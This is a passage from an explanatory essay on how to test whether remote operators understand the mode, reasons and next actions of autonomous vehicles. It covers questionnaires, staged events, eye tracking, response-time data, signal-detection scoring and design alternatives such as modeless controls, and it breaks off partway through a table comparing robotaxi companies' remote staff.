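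If the tester asks questions while the system is running, the ship can change mode before the operator answers. The tester should log the times of the question and the answer, and set aside cases in which the correct answer changed in between.

### Scores that look better than they are

An operator can get an excellent score without paying attention. If the survey ship follows its route 90% of the time and the tester stops the simulation at random, someone who always answers "route-following" will be right about 90% of the time. The table below covers 200 questions about the mode, with 180 asked while the ship is following its route and five in each of the other four modes.

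| Operator | Correct during route-following | Correct in the other modes | Overall score | Average of the five modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "route-following" | 180 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 90% | 20% |
| Notices every change, but sometimes reports one that hasn't happened | 162 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 91% | 98% |

The overall scores differ by one percentage point, although the first operator would miss every event that matters. Scoring each mode separately and then averaging the scores reveals the difference. But the second operator reported 18 changes that had not happened, which lowered the average by only two points. On a real ship, such an operator might interrupt a survey unnecessarily. The results for each mode should therefore appear separately and show both missed changes and false reports.

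Random stops also produce very few questions about the rare modes. The tester can add stops soon after mode changes, as long as enough stops fall in ordinary running to keep operators from learning that a stop means something has changed. How many are enough depends on the error rate the test has to rule out.

Separate scores for mode, reason and next action can flatter an operator too. Suppose someone gets each of them right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all three right at the same stop is

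0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. To have all three right 95% of the time, the operator would need to score about 98.3% on each. In practice the errors will tend to come together, because someone who has the mode wrong will often have the reason wrong as well, and this pushes the joint figure up towards 95%. It can't fall below 85%, the figure if no two errors ever happened at the same stop. A tester doesn't have to assume any of this. It is enough to count the stops at which the operator got everything right.

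Guessing is a bigger problem with yes-or-no questions. Smith and colleagues asked six questions at each of Endsley's three levels whenever they stopped the simulation, and participants got an average of 4.87 out of six right, or 81%. A participant who knew nothing would get about half right. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it only about 62% of the time. Offering four or five choices, including "don't know", makes lucky guesses less likely.

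Results should report "don't know" separately from wrong answers. An operator who says "don't know" lacks mode awareness but isn't confused about the mode, and will probably look at the screen before acting, whereas one who is wrongly certain that the ship has stopped for traffic has no reason to check. Asking operators how sure they are helps find these confident errors.

Smith and colleagues also adjusted their scores for difficulty. A correct answer earned one point minus the proportion of participants who got that question right, and a wrong answer lost that same proportion. If 90% of participants knew the answer, a correct reply earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 0.9. This suited their purpose, which was to compare people and moments rather than parts of the system. But in a safety test, if only one operator in ten knew when the ship would leave for harbour, each wrong answer would lose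 just 0.1, and a serious fault in the display would barely affect the scores.

### Displays that explain themselves

The three questions also work as a guide to what a display should contain. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory built a model of "agent transparency" on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A display at the first level shows the automated system's current actions and goals. The second level adds the system's reasoning, including the constraints it is working under, and the third adds its predictions and how uncertain they are.

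These levels correspond only roughly to mode, reason and next action, because the model counts the system's present plan as first-level information and keeps the third level for expected results. The model is still useful for checking the survey ship's labels. HOLD gives only the mode. HOLD, THEN RETURN adds the next action, and an operator who knows the ship well can work out the reason, since only a link failure leads to that sequence. LINK LOST: HOLDING, RETURN IN 6 MIN would state the reason, so operators wouldn't have to work it out.

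Transparency describes what a display offers, and only a test can show how much of that the operator takes in. More information can even reduce awareness. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) developed a set of questions for people watching driving videos as a remote operator would. She then used questions to test whether a rear-view picture or sound from the scene helped people build awareness. They did worse with the rear-view picture, even though it contained true and relevant information.

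Mutzenich's validation also shows why a general questionnaire is not enough to test mode awareness. Her analysis grouped the questions under four headings: spatial and environmental awareness, anticipating hazards, dynamic driving actions, and other road users. None of these covers the vehicle's mode or why the vehicle is in it, so a remote operator could do very well on such a test without knowing whether the vehicle was waiting for traffic or for a human.

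In *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Ezeagba (2025) came closer to asking about the machine itself. Participants sat in a tractor cab and searched the internet on one screen while a second showed a simulated autonomous crop sprayer. When a warning came, they picked from lists what they thought it meant and how urgent it was, and Ezeagba recorded their accuracy and response time. Among single-sense warnings, visual ones worked best for understanding and speed, and vibration worked worst.

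In Ezeagba's comparison of combined warnings, experienced farmers who were given both a light and a sound judged urgency correctly 86.7% of the time. This was lower than in the other conditions, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.147). The experiment is a good model for testing whether operators understand an announcement. It doesn't test whether they know about an unannounced mode change, because every question followed an alert.

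### Asking operators to rate themselves

Writing questions for one system and one task takes time. Many testers instead ask operators afterwards how aware they felt. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has ten items under three headings. Demand covers how unstable, complex and changeable the situation was. Supply covers how alert and focused the operator was and how much capacity was left over. Understanding covers the quantity and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The total is

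situation awareness = Understanding + Supply − Demand

The same form works for a ship, a car or an aircraft, and nobody has to stop the simulation to use it. But operators can't report what they don't know they missed.

Suppose two operators see the ship in its fallback hold and rate each item from 1 to 10. The first is sure that the ship has stopped for a fishing boat. Everything seems calm and clear, so this operator gives 8 for each of the three Understanding items, 7 for each of the four Supply items and 2 for each of the three Demand items, for a total of 24 + 28 − 6 = 46. The second has noticed that there is no fishing boat and is trying to work out what happened. This operator gives 4 for each Understanding item, 7 for each Supply item and 6 for each Demand item, for a total of 12 + 28 − 18 = 22. The second operator is closer to the right answer but scores less than half as much as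 the first.

Researchers still use the method to study new problems in supervision. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 people to monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds of automatic travel, up to three other vehicles or drones closed in. Participants had camera images, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each threat, or both. They did three trials in each of the six combinations of vehicle and display, and after every trial they filled in SART and the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire.

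Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, where threats could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight positions on the ground. The vest raised the awareness ratings without a significant change in workload. With the drone, the average was 15.98 for pictures alone and 21.52 for the vest alone. With the car, it rose from 21.28 to 23.69, and to 25.45 with both together. (The text of the paper gives 23.69 for this last condition as well, but the component scores add up to the 25.45 in its table.)

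People therefore felt more aware with every screen off than with the pictures on. They may really have been more aware, since the vest gave the direction of each threat directly, whereas people using the cameras had to search four pictures for it. But clear cues could also have made people feel more aware without making them more accurate. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles, which could have been checked against the simulator's record, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings. The experiment also involved no mode changes, so it does not directly show whether a remote operator would notice one.

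The study also illustrates an old complaint that much of SART measures workload. In all six conditions, Demand ratings rose with reported workload, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a stable link between awareness and workload. They also cite earlier research in which licensed control-room operators' Demand and Supply ratings grouped together with the mental demand, time pressure and effort items of the workload questionnaire. Part of the link may therefore arise because the two questionnaires measure some of the same things.

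Green and colleagues report that, in a review of many studies, SART self-ratings did not predict scores on factual questions. They consider self-ratings adequate where a system only has to avoid harming awareness, but caution against relying on them where awareness is critical. For mode awareness, a self-rating is most useful alongside a factual question, since a high rating with a wrong answer suggests the operator would not have thought to check the mode.

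### Estimating awareness from the body

If sensors could detect when an operator had lost track, nobody would have to interrupt with questions. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, which recorded the brain's electrical activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and the skin's electrical response. Participants spent 24 minutes in a simulation, watching gauges, answering radio calls, managing fuel and taking over when an autopilot failed. The simulation stopped twelve times for 18 questions, and the researchers tried to predict the scores from the sensor readings.

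Smith and colleagues measured success on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average score. Their basic models reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. Making a separate prediction from each sensor and combining the results raised comprehension to 0.29 and the total to 0.41. A version with only brain activity and eye movements reached 0.48 on the total. When they scrambled the scores 50 times and repeated the analysis, none of the scrambled versions did as well as the real data, so the readings do seem to contain some information about awareness.

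These figures may overstate how well the method would work in a control room. The researchers tested each model on scores held back from training, but they had trained it on other scores from the same people, so the study doesn't show how well it would work for a new operator. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring rounds, so a held-back score could have shared some answers with scores in the training data. Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be useful for stepping in during real operations.

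Even a much better prediction would not show whether the operator knows why the survey ship stopped. An operator can be alert, look at the right screen and still be firmly mistaken about the reason. A total awareness score does not identify which belief is wrong. At most, a tester might use the sensors to decide when to ask a question.

### Do the questions themselves distort the result?

Critics of SAGAT argue that blanking the screens turns it into a memory test. In Endsley's early experiments with the method, people could answer questions up to five minutes after a stop without signs of forgetting, and up to three stops in a 15-minute run did not harm their performance. These results are reassuring, though they come from the person who devised the method. Smith and colleagues, one of whom also works on SAGAT-style questions, still limited each stop to 18 questions because they feared that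 a longer list would draw on long-term memory.

A harder version of the objection is that operators don't need to remember what they can look up. If the survey ship's screen shows a clear countdown, an operator who can't recall the number with the screens off has lost nothing important. Whether this is right depends on how much time the operator has to respond. With six minutes left before the ship leaves, a glance at the countdown is good enough, and a live question is the fairer test. The crew of Watchkeeper WK050 had about six seconds for the whole emergency. They had little time to search a display for the automatic abort, so what they already knew when the aircraft began to climb mattered far more. Testers can choose the method based on how much time operators would have, and use both where an operator might face either situation.

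Live questions can point the operator to the answer. "What will the survey ship do next?" makes an operator look at the survey ship. An operator who hadn't noticed that it had stopped may then see this, read the label and answer correctly within a few seconds. Answer times can help reveal this, since an operator who has to discover the stop should take longer than one who already knew about it. But with a good label the difference could be small, and a slow answer may only mean that the operator was finishing a sentence on the radio.

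Asking about other ships and topics as well weakens the hint, but can't undo it once the operator has looked. After a question about a particular event, the tester has to treat the operator as warned about it. This is also true after a freeze, because the operator returns to the screens knowing that somebody thought the stopped ship was worth asking about. The cleanest arrangement is to ask about each critical event once and not count anything the operator does about it afterwards.

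Testers can also measure the effect of the hint by putting a second group of operators through the same link failure without questions and comparing how soon each group reacts to the ship's departure. If the questioned group reacts sooner, the questions have acted as an alarm that operators would not have at sea.

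## The view that operators should be judged by what they do

A tester who asks nothing can't raise that alarm. People who distrust questions would rather stage an event, log when the mode changes, and see whether the operator does the right thing in time. They argue that an operator's beliefs about a ship matter for safety only because they lead the operator to give the right command or leave the controls alone, which a test can observe directly.

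Supporters of this view can also point to people who knew what was happening and did too little about it. Midkiff and Hansman (1993) put two-pilot airline crews through nine staged situations in a simulator to find out how they used the radio calls they overheard between controllers and other aircraft. In one situation, the controller did not tell the crew to turn towards the runway, although they could hear the aircraft ahead and behind get that instruction. The crews' behaviour suggested that they had noticed, but they were reluctant to assume the controller was wrong and did not react strongly. If asked about the situation, they would probably have answered correctly.

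Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson describe this case in a conference volume edited by Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. They add that in an experiment on autopilot modes, what pilots did under time pressure often differed from what they later said they would do. They accept that questions measure knowledge more accurately, but claim that the final test of a system should show whether people take the correct action with it. In their view, answers to questions allow only a reasonable guess about what people will do.

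### An event with a different right answer in each mode

Pritchett and colleagues call their method testable responses. The tester stages a situation in which anyone who understands what is happening has to take a definite action. This is easier with professional operators, because their procedures often dictate the response. The situations must be believable and should cover the important cases. Midkiff and Hansman chose their nine situations from those that pilots had rated most important in a survey.

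In a test of mode awareness, the right response must also depend on the mode. If another vessel is about to hit the survey ship and the operator should turn away whatever the mode, the event tests only whether the operator saw the other vessel.

Two events on the survey ship meet this requirement. In both, the ship stops while the operator is dealing with an engine alarm on another ship. In the first, the tester cuts the link for 40 seconds. In the second, a colleague working for the tester orders the ship to hold position and lowers the instrument on its cable. When the operator looks back, the sea is empty and the ship is stopped on its survey line. Two minutes later, the survey manager sends the same message in both events, asking the operator to finish the line as soon as possible. Standing orders require the operator to raise any instrument before moving the ship out of an ordered hold.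 Commands take two seconds to reach the ship.

| | Link failure | Ordered hold |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the ship's log | Link lost at 10:00:00; fallback hold begins at 10:00:30; link back at 10:00:40 | Hold command arrives at 10:00:30; instrument in the water at 10:01:30 |
| Label on the screen | HOLD, THEN RETURN | HOLD |
| Correct action | Press "resume route" | Raise the instrument, then press "resume route" |
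| Deadline | 10:10:28, two seconds before the ship leaves for harbour | The instrument must be up before the ship moves |
| Action that reveals mode confusion | Trying to raise an instrument that is already on board | Pressing "resume route" with the instrument still down |

A wrong command is better evidence of what the operator believes than a missing one. Someone who presses "resume route" in the second event has probably mistaken an ordered hold for a fallback hold. Someone who does nothing in the first event may think the ship is waiting for traffic, or may not have read the message yet.

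The manager's message reveals what the operator believes, but it also draws attention to the ship. It is a weaker hint than a question about the mode, and such messages are part of the job. A tester who wants to know whether operators would notice the stop unprompted has to leave the message out, but there are then more possible explanations when an operator does nothing.

Operators don't always reach the planned situation on schedule. In a flight simulator, a pilot who flies a little slower than expected may never meet the aircraft that was supposed to cause a near-collision. Pritchett and colleagues had software steer the other aircraft relative to the pilot's own position and start events on a cue. The planned situations occurred reliably unless the pilot flew at an extreme limit of performance. On the survey ship, the tester would cut the link when the operator opened the engine alarm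 rather than at a fixed time.

The tester should also decide beforehand how to score partial responses. When crews in Midkiff and Hansman's study overheard that another aircraft was still on their landing runway, they were expected to break off the landing at once, but many first asked the controller or each other about it. A survey ship operator who opens the ship's event log or calls the colleague has also noticed something, and should be scored separately from one who does nothing. But if the ship leaves for harbour before the operator finishes checking, the response came too late.

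### Twelve pilots in the wrong descent mode

Cockpit researchers used staged events to test mode awareness well before anyone considered remote ships. One was Sarter and Woods's aborted take-off, and an accident prompted another. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 descending at about 3,300 feet per minute hit high ground on its approach to Strasbourg, and the suspected cause was a mode error. The autopilot could descend at a chosen angle or a chosen vertical speed. Pilots set both with the same knob, and the original display showed each as two digits, so "-32" meant a gentle slope of 3.2 degrees in one mode and 3,200 feet per minute in the other.

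Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated this error with 12 airline pilots in a simulator. They told the pilots that the study was about landing in poor visibility and when pilots took over by hand. Each pilot called out the autopilot settings, and an experimenter playing the second pilot entered them. After three normal approaches, the experimenter secretly selected vertical speed instead of angle.

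One pilot noticed the nose drop immediately and asked for the right mode. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six more took over after about 2,800 feet, which at that rate of descent is more than 50 seconds, and which would have been too late at Strasbourg. The other four were still descending when the aircraft hit the ground. (The paper's summary puts seven pilots in the group of six, which would make 13 altogether.)

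Eight pilots acted, two of them soon enough, but only one had identified the mode. The other seven were reacting to the steep descent and meant to look for the cause once they had the aircraft under control. Taking over by hand is a sensible response to a dive whatever caused it, so the takeovers show only that the pilots noticed the dive. Some pilots revealed more about what they believed by asking for a slightly shallower angle, which makes sense only to someone who thinks the autopilot is flying an angle.

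None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and the simulator, like the aircraft that crashed, had no ground proximity warning. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how trained A320 crews would perform. But *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (2020), which reports a simulator study at NASA, describes mode confusion as still prevalent on commercial airliners.

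### Looking at the mode without acting on it

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) added a record of where pilots looked. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulated hour-long trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles, during which the researchers introduced false mode indications and wrong modes. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe one of these events. During the cruise, the autopilot was in a mode called VNAV ALT, but it had to be in VNAV PTH for the aircraft to begin its descent at the planned point.

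Four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT indication and did nothing to change the mode. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and did not understand why.

A record of commands alone would have shown 16 identical failures. The eye tracker let the researchers distinguish the nine pilots who had looked at the mode indication from the seven for whom no look was reported. A more noticeable indication might have helped the seven. The nine had either not taken in which VNAV mode was shown or not known what it would do. The researchers also tested pilots' knowledge by asking them how each of these modes behaves.

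A gaze record proves that someone's eyes rested on part of the screen at a certain time, but not that the person was thinking about what was there. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots daydream while facing their instruments, or listen to a complicated radio message with their eyes on a display. People can also overlook something in plain view when they are concentrating on something else. In one experiment, almost half of the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.

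An operator who never looked at the label is unlikely to know what it showed, so not looking is stronger evidence of a problem than looking is of awareness. But people notice some changes from the corner of the eye, and on the survey ship, an operator could also hear about the hold from the colleague who ordered it.

Average viewing times are of little use for mode changes. An operator could spend a third of a shift looking at the survey ship and not glance at it in the five minutes after it stopped. The tester needs the time from the new label's appearance to the operator's first look at it. This is harder to measure when symbols move around a map. NASA's MPATH, a research control station for small drones, logs the operator's inputs and each item's changing screen position with time stamps, so researchers can match them with a separate gaze record. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy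 Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, reports usability trials with six and seven operators, each controlling one aircraft. The trials did not test mode awareness, but a station like this could record the data such a test needs.

Mumaw and Billman, one of whom worked on the 2007 experiment, suggest that the right control action may be the "gold standard" for judging a pilot's awareness, because it implies that nothing went wrong between seeing and acting. They still recommend checking whether the pilot understood what the mode would do.

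### How long a remote pilot takes to respond

Slow controls can make a well-informed operator look confused. NASA researchers studying remote pilots use the term "measured response" for the time between an air traffic controller's instruction and the aircraft's manoeuvre appearing on the controller's radar. They split this time into stages, including the pilot's spoken reply, the pilot's input and the aircraft's reaction. In *NASA's UAS Integration into the NAS*, Fern, Rorie and Shively summarise an experiment by Rorie and Fern (2014) that compared three ways of controlling a simulated drone. The pilot edits points on the planned route in waypoint mode, enters a new heading, speed or altitude in autopilot mode, and uses a stick and throttle in manual mode.

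| Control mode | Seconds to begin a response | Seconds to enter the change | Seconds to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 6 | 33 | 54 |
| Autopilot | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| Manual | 4 | 1 | 27 |

Outside the two stages, each total includes another 15 to 22 seconds. Most of the difference between waypoint mode and the others comes from entering the change. In a test with a 40-second limit, the average waypoint pilot would fail and the average pilot in either other mode would pass, even if they all understood the instruction equally well.

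The researchers measured speed, so they didn't need to find out whether pilots knew which mode they were in. The main lesson for a mode test is to log the times of both the first input and the completed command. The first input is closer to when the operator understood what to do, but the command must be completed before the deadline. An operator who starts early enough but finishes late probably needs better controls rather than a clearer mode label.

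In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern separated kinds of response further. Six licensed pilots with no drone experience flew simulated drones in the busy airspace around Los Angeles and responded to alerts to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Kenny and Fern measured how often the pilots responded, how often they did what the alert required, how long they took, and how often they had started to change course before the alert.

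| How the pilot responded | Average time | Responded | Complied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a point on the route | 10.75 s | 86% | 74% |
| Used a shortcut for entering altitude | 12.20 s | 74% | 64% |
| Accepted or rejected a change proposed by the software | 3.45 s | 96% | 90% |

With the altitude shortcut, 42% of the pilots' responses began before the alert. Pilots explained that the controls took too long, so they started early when they saw a conflict coming. A tester who counted only responses after the alert would have missed these early responses. Some of the failures to comply were also unrelated to awareness. Pilots judged that there would be no collision, turned instead of climbing or descending, or typed the wrong altitude by accident.

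For proposed changes, the software changed the altitude by itself if the pilot didn't answer within five seconds. Kenny and Fern give this as one possible reason for the high compliance, which makes this result look best. Anyone who looked only at whether the aircraft climbed could credit the pilot with the software's action. The same problem exists on a ship under "delegated" control, where silence counts as consent. To learn anything from an operator's silence there, the tester has to include some announcements that the operator ought to refuse.

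### Operators who step in when nothing is wrong

A test that checked only for missed actions would not detect an error like the engine cut that brought down Watchkeeper WK050. An operator who intervenes in a system that is working properly may be wrong about why it is in its current mode or what it will do next.

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, came across this problem while testing the opposite expectation. Their 24 participants each watched videos of automated cars on one large screen, in fleets of three, five, seven and nine, for 15 minutes per fleet. When a car stopped, participants had to decide whether it was stuck and, if so, hand it to another operator. Each video came with a text message giving the reason for the stop, a timer showing how long the car had been stationary, and a coloured border. The border was green when the car was not stopped, amber after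 ten seconds at a standstill, and red when the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

Once in each 15-minute session, a car stayed still for much longer than ten seconds without the border changing. Participants called for help more often, both for cars that were meant to prompt an intervention (p = 0.004) and for cars they should have left alone (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the cars that needed help.

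Bogg and Birrell suggest that an unresolved situation makes people tense and that doing something feels more responsible than waiting. The amber border relieved this pressure by making the car seem aware of its situation. The colours may offer a simpler explanation, because a green border on a stationary car signalled that it had not stopped. A participant could reasonably conclude that the car had failed to detect its own state and needed help, in which case the intervention was unnecessary but not careless.

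The experiment gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. Each person saw two altered stops of each kind, so an individual's intervention rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The altered stop was always the last one for that car in the session, so tiredness or impatience may also have contributed.

Other results connect the interventions more closely to what participants believed. Of the unnecessary interventions, 53.7% happened while passengers were getting in or out, when the average stop lasted 45 seconds. Longer stops were much more likely to prompt an intervention (r = 0.83). One participant started with the right reason for the stop but said they began to doubt that it was deliberate as time passed without news. They lost confidence because the timer showed how long the car had waited but nothing showed whether the passengers were making progress.

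Testers should treat an unnecessary intervention as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of mode confusion. An operator can know why a car has stopped and still call for help out of caution, or because cars have got stuck in that situation before.

### Counting misses and false interventions

A miss occurs when the system needs a command and the operator doesn't give the right one before the deadline. A false intervention occurs when the operator gives a command when they should have left the system alone. The two rates need separate denominators because misses can occur only when action is needed and false interventions only when it isn't.

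Suppose a tester stages 40 stops like those in the car experiment, 20 of which need help, first with an alert and then without it. These results are invented:

| | Misses in 20 stops that need help | False interventions in 20 stops that don't | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the alert | 4 | 2 | 34 of 40 |
| Without the alert | 1 | 6 | 33 of 40 |

The overall scores are almost the same, although the operator behaves quite differently. Signal detection theory, which began as a way of studying how people pick out faint signals, separates an operator's ability to tell two situations apart from their readiness to act. The usual measure of the ability is

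d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the proportion of stops needing help in which the operator helped, F is the proportion of the others in which the operator intervened, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With the alert, H is 0.80 and F is 0.10, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Without it, H is 0.95 and F is 0.30, so d′ = 1.64 + 0.52 = 2.16. The operator is no better at recognising a stuck car without the alert, only quicker to call for help.

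In the real experiment, both kinds of intervention also rose together, as they would if participants had become more ready to act. Bogg and Birrell compared each rate separately and did not calculate d′, so their tests don't show whether participants also became better or worse at telling the stops apart.

The harm from a change like this depends on how often real vehicles need help. If five in every 100 stops require it, the invented operator would rescue an average of 4.75 cars per 100 stops without the alert and 4 with it, while false interventions would rise from 9.5 to 28.5. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of stop does not show this, so the tester should apply the measured rates of rescue and false intervention to the mix of events expected in service. Operators can also intervene between staged events, and these interventions are best reported per hour of supervision.

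### Right for the wrong reason

The main objection to judging operators by their actions is that people can act correctly by luck or habit, like the pilot in Sarter and Woods's take-off event who was only following procedure. Messages can create a similar habit. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, participants helped 92% of the time when a car displayed a request for help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Following the messages works well until a car gets stuck without detecting it, and the experiment included cars that stopped without displaying a reason.

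Pairs of similar events can expose a habit. An operator who always presses "resume route" when the survey ship has stopped will respond correctly to a link failure, but will drag the instrument along the seabed during an ordered hold. One who always checks for an instrument first will avoid the damage, but will show the habit after a link failure by trying to raise an instrument that is already on board. To pass, an operator has to handle both events correctly. Someone who guesses between the two responses has a one-in-four chance of passing one pair and a one-in-64 chance of passing three.

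The pairs also test the display, since an operator who had only the old HOLD label to rely on could not reliably pass. If nearly everyone failed one of the two events, the tester should suspect a problem with the label before suspecting one with the operators.

Operators start to expect events that are repeated. Johnson and Pritchett gave each pilot the wrong descent mode only once, which kept the surprise but produced only one result per pilot. On the survey ship, the tester can separate the two halves of a pair with other work and give half of the operators the ordered hold first. The first event of each kind should also be reported separately, since it comes closest to a surprise at sea.

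Questioning operators after they act can show why they acted. Johnson and Pritchett learned by questioning pilots afterwards that seven of the eight who acted had not identified the mode. The best time to ask is as soon as the log records the command, before the ship's movement shows whether it was right. A question at this point can't influence the action it is about, as the stops in SAGAT and the live questions in SPAM can, but it can influence the next one. If the tester asks about the first half of a pair straight away, the operator will be on guard for the second, so the question may have to wait until both are over. By then the operator may have forgotten the reason for the action, or thought of a better one.

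Michael Vidulich, writing in Garland and Endsley's volume, considers staged events precise and unobtrusive but warns that they may also be too narrow to represent a pilot's awareness of a whole mission. The mission's overall result is too broad a measure, because weather, equipment and luck affect it too. He proposes scoring many small actions throughout a flight against the pilot's goals at each stage, for instance whether the pilot has selected the right target.

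More measurements help only if the actions depend on what the operator knows. In the same volume, John Reising describes an experiment in which researchers checked whether pilots' use of the zoom on an electronic chart was related to their answers to questions about the chart. After testing seven of the planned 16 pilots, they had found no relationship. Reising's explanation is that skills such as flying accurately or working the zoom are largely automatic and too far removed from understanding. Pressing "resume route" is an equally simple movement, but in the paired events the right moment to press it depends on why the ship has stopped.

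An operator may give the same commands whether or not they know certain things, such as what a ship in its fallback hold will do next. People who favour judging operators by behaviour would say that such knowledge doesn't matter until something depends on it, and that a tester who thinks it matters should stage a situation in which something does. For example, if the harbour master calls to ask whether the entrance will be clear for the next hour, an operator who expects the ship to return will warn that it is on its way, while one who expects it to stay will say that nothing is coming.

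## The view that safety should not depend on the operator's awareness

Another way to answer the harbour master's question is to have the survey ship send its departure time and route to the harbour as soon as it enters its fallback state. The harbour master would then have the right answer even if the operator thought the ship was staying put. Engineers who favour this approach accept that operators will sometimes be wrong about the mode, and try to build systems in which the mistake does no harm.

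The cockpit experiments support this view, since many of the pilots failed to correct a wrong mode even with the instruments of a single aircraft in front of them. A remote operator may have to monitor several vehicles, sit through long periods in which nothing happens, and rely on a screen that goes out of date whenever the link fails.

Leaving the operator's beliefs out also makes a design easier to check, because the analyst no longer needs a model of them. If the ship has to be safe whatever the operator does, the model checker can send any command at any time. For the instrument on its cable, the rule to prove is

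instrument in the water → ship does not move along its route

The search tries "resume route" in every state the ship can reach, including the moments around a mode change, and reports any sequence that breaks the rule.

### Controls that work the same way in every mode

A wrong command often does harm because its effect depends on the mode. *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* (Williams, 2007) compared the controls of 15 drones from nine manufacturers for the US Federal Aviation Administration and recommended a modeless design.

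Moving the Predator drone's joystick forward or back normally commands a rate of climb, but in a mode called airspeed hold, the same movement commands airspeed. The aircraft changes speed partly by raising or lowering its nose, so the attitude display moves much as it would after a climb command. A pilot who has forgotten that airspeed hold is on could take this as confirmation that the aircraft is responding as intended.

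In a modeless design, the pilot could set a point on the route, an altitude or a rate of turn without first selecting a mode. Williams thought that pilots would probably move route points on a map and use separate on-screen controls for the more basic commands. He did not build or test such a design. The closest evidence he cites is a study of airline crews who had to change their flight plan. Compared with crews in the older DC-9, those in the more automated MD-88 reported a higher workload, took longer and communicated twice as much during the abnormal period. The MD-88 crews had more ways to make the change, which is consistent with the argument for fewer modes, but the two cockpits also differed in other ways.

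To verify a modeless design, an engineer checks that each command u has the same effect in any two modes:

effect(u, m₁) = effect(u, m₂)

The survey ship's "resume route" command fails this test because it restarts the survey in one mode and sends the ship towards a fishing boat in another. It would pass if it always meant "return to the survey line once the way is clear and nothing is in the water".

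This prevents mistakes about what a command will do, but the operator could still be surprised when the ship turns for harbour by itself.

### Commands that the vehicle refuses

Designers can also keep a command's ordinary meaning and have the vehicle refuse it when it would be dangerous. Aircraft do this through envelope protection, software that keeps them within their performance limits whatever the pilot commands. Williams reports that when pilots used controls that set bank angle and climb rate and left the rest to automation, they flew more precisely, made fewer procedural blunders and had more attention to spare. He also notes that Boeing and Airbus disagreed about how to implement envelope protection.

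On the survey ship, the software could refuse a "resume route" command while the instrument is in the water. Proving this rule would show that the logic works, but the ship also needs a sensor to detect whether the instrument is on board. Testers therefore have to make the sensor wrongly report that the instrument is on board, then wrongly report that it is in the water, and check what the ship does in each case.

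A rejected command can also surprise the operator. A ship that accepts "resume route" in an empty sea but rejects it near a fishing boat breaks Byrnes and Sturton's rule of operator authority by design. The screen has to show that the ship rejected the command and why, or the operator may assume that it has resumed its route.

The system may also refuse a command the operator needs. Suppose a tanker is heading for the survey ship, and the only way to avoid it in time is to move off along the survey line with the instrument still down. Losing the instrument would be much better than a collision. A ban on cutting the engine in flight would have saved Watchkeeper WK050. But its sensors had missed the touchdown, so if the aircraft had stayed on the grass, the same ban could have kept the pilot from stopping it.

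Williams borrows a test for how much control to take away from the pilot, who should keep the minimum needed to deal with any reasonably likely emergency. His own examples of what may require more basic controls include instructions from air traffic control, other aircraft and bad weather. The survey ship could have an override, but the operator would need to know why the ship had refused in order to decide whether to use it. The operator's awareness would then matter again, but only for this one decision, which testers can identify in advance.

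### Stopping without help

A fallback state has to work even when the operator doesn't respond. To verify this, the analyst cuts the link in every state the model can reach, allows no further commands, and checks that the vehicle always reaches its fallback state within a set time. Testers then repeat the most difficult cases with a real vehicle, for example by cutting the link halfway through a turn.

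These checks show that the vehicle stops, but its safety then depends on where it stops. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a power outage in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 of Waymo's driverless cars. In July 2026 the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, gave developers until the end of the month to stop their vehicles from blocking emergency crews. A stationary car may protect its passengers but block an ambulance, and the survey ship could hold position perfectly but be in the middle of a shipping lane.

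### Robotaxi staff who advise and staff who can drive

Driverless taxis are the largest current trial of these ideas. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in the US how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's remote staff can offer information and advice, but a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers a truck's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

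Five of the other companies gave similar answers, but Tesla did not. The table combines the companies' letters with the transmission delays they reported to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which published them in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does without them | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
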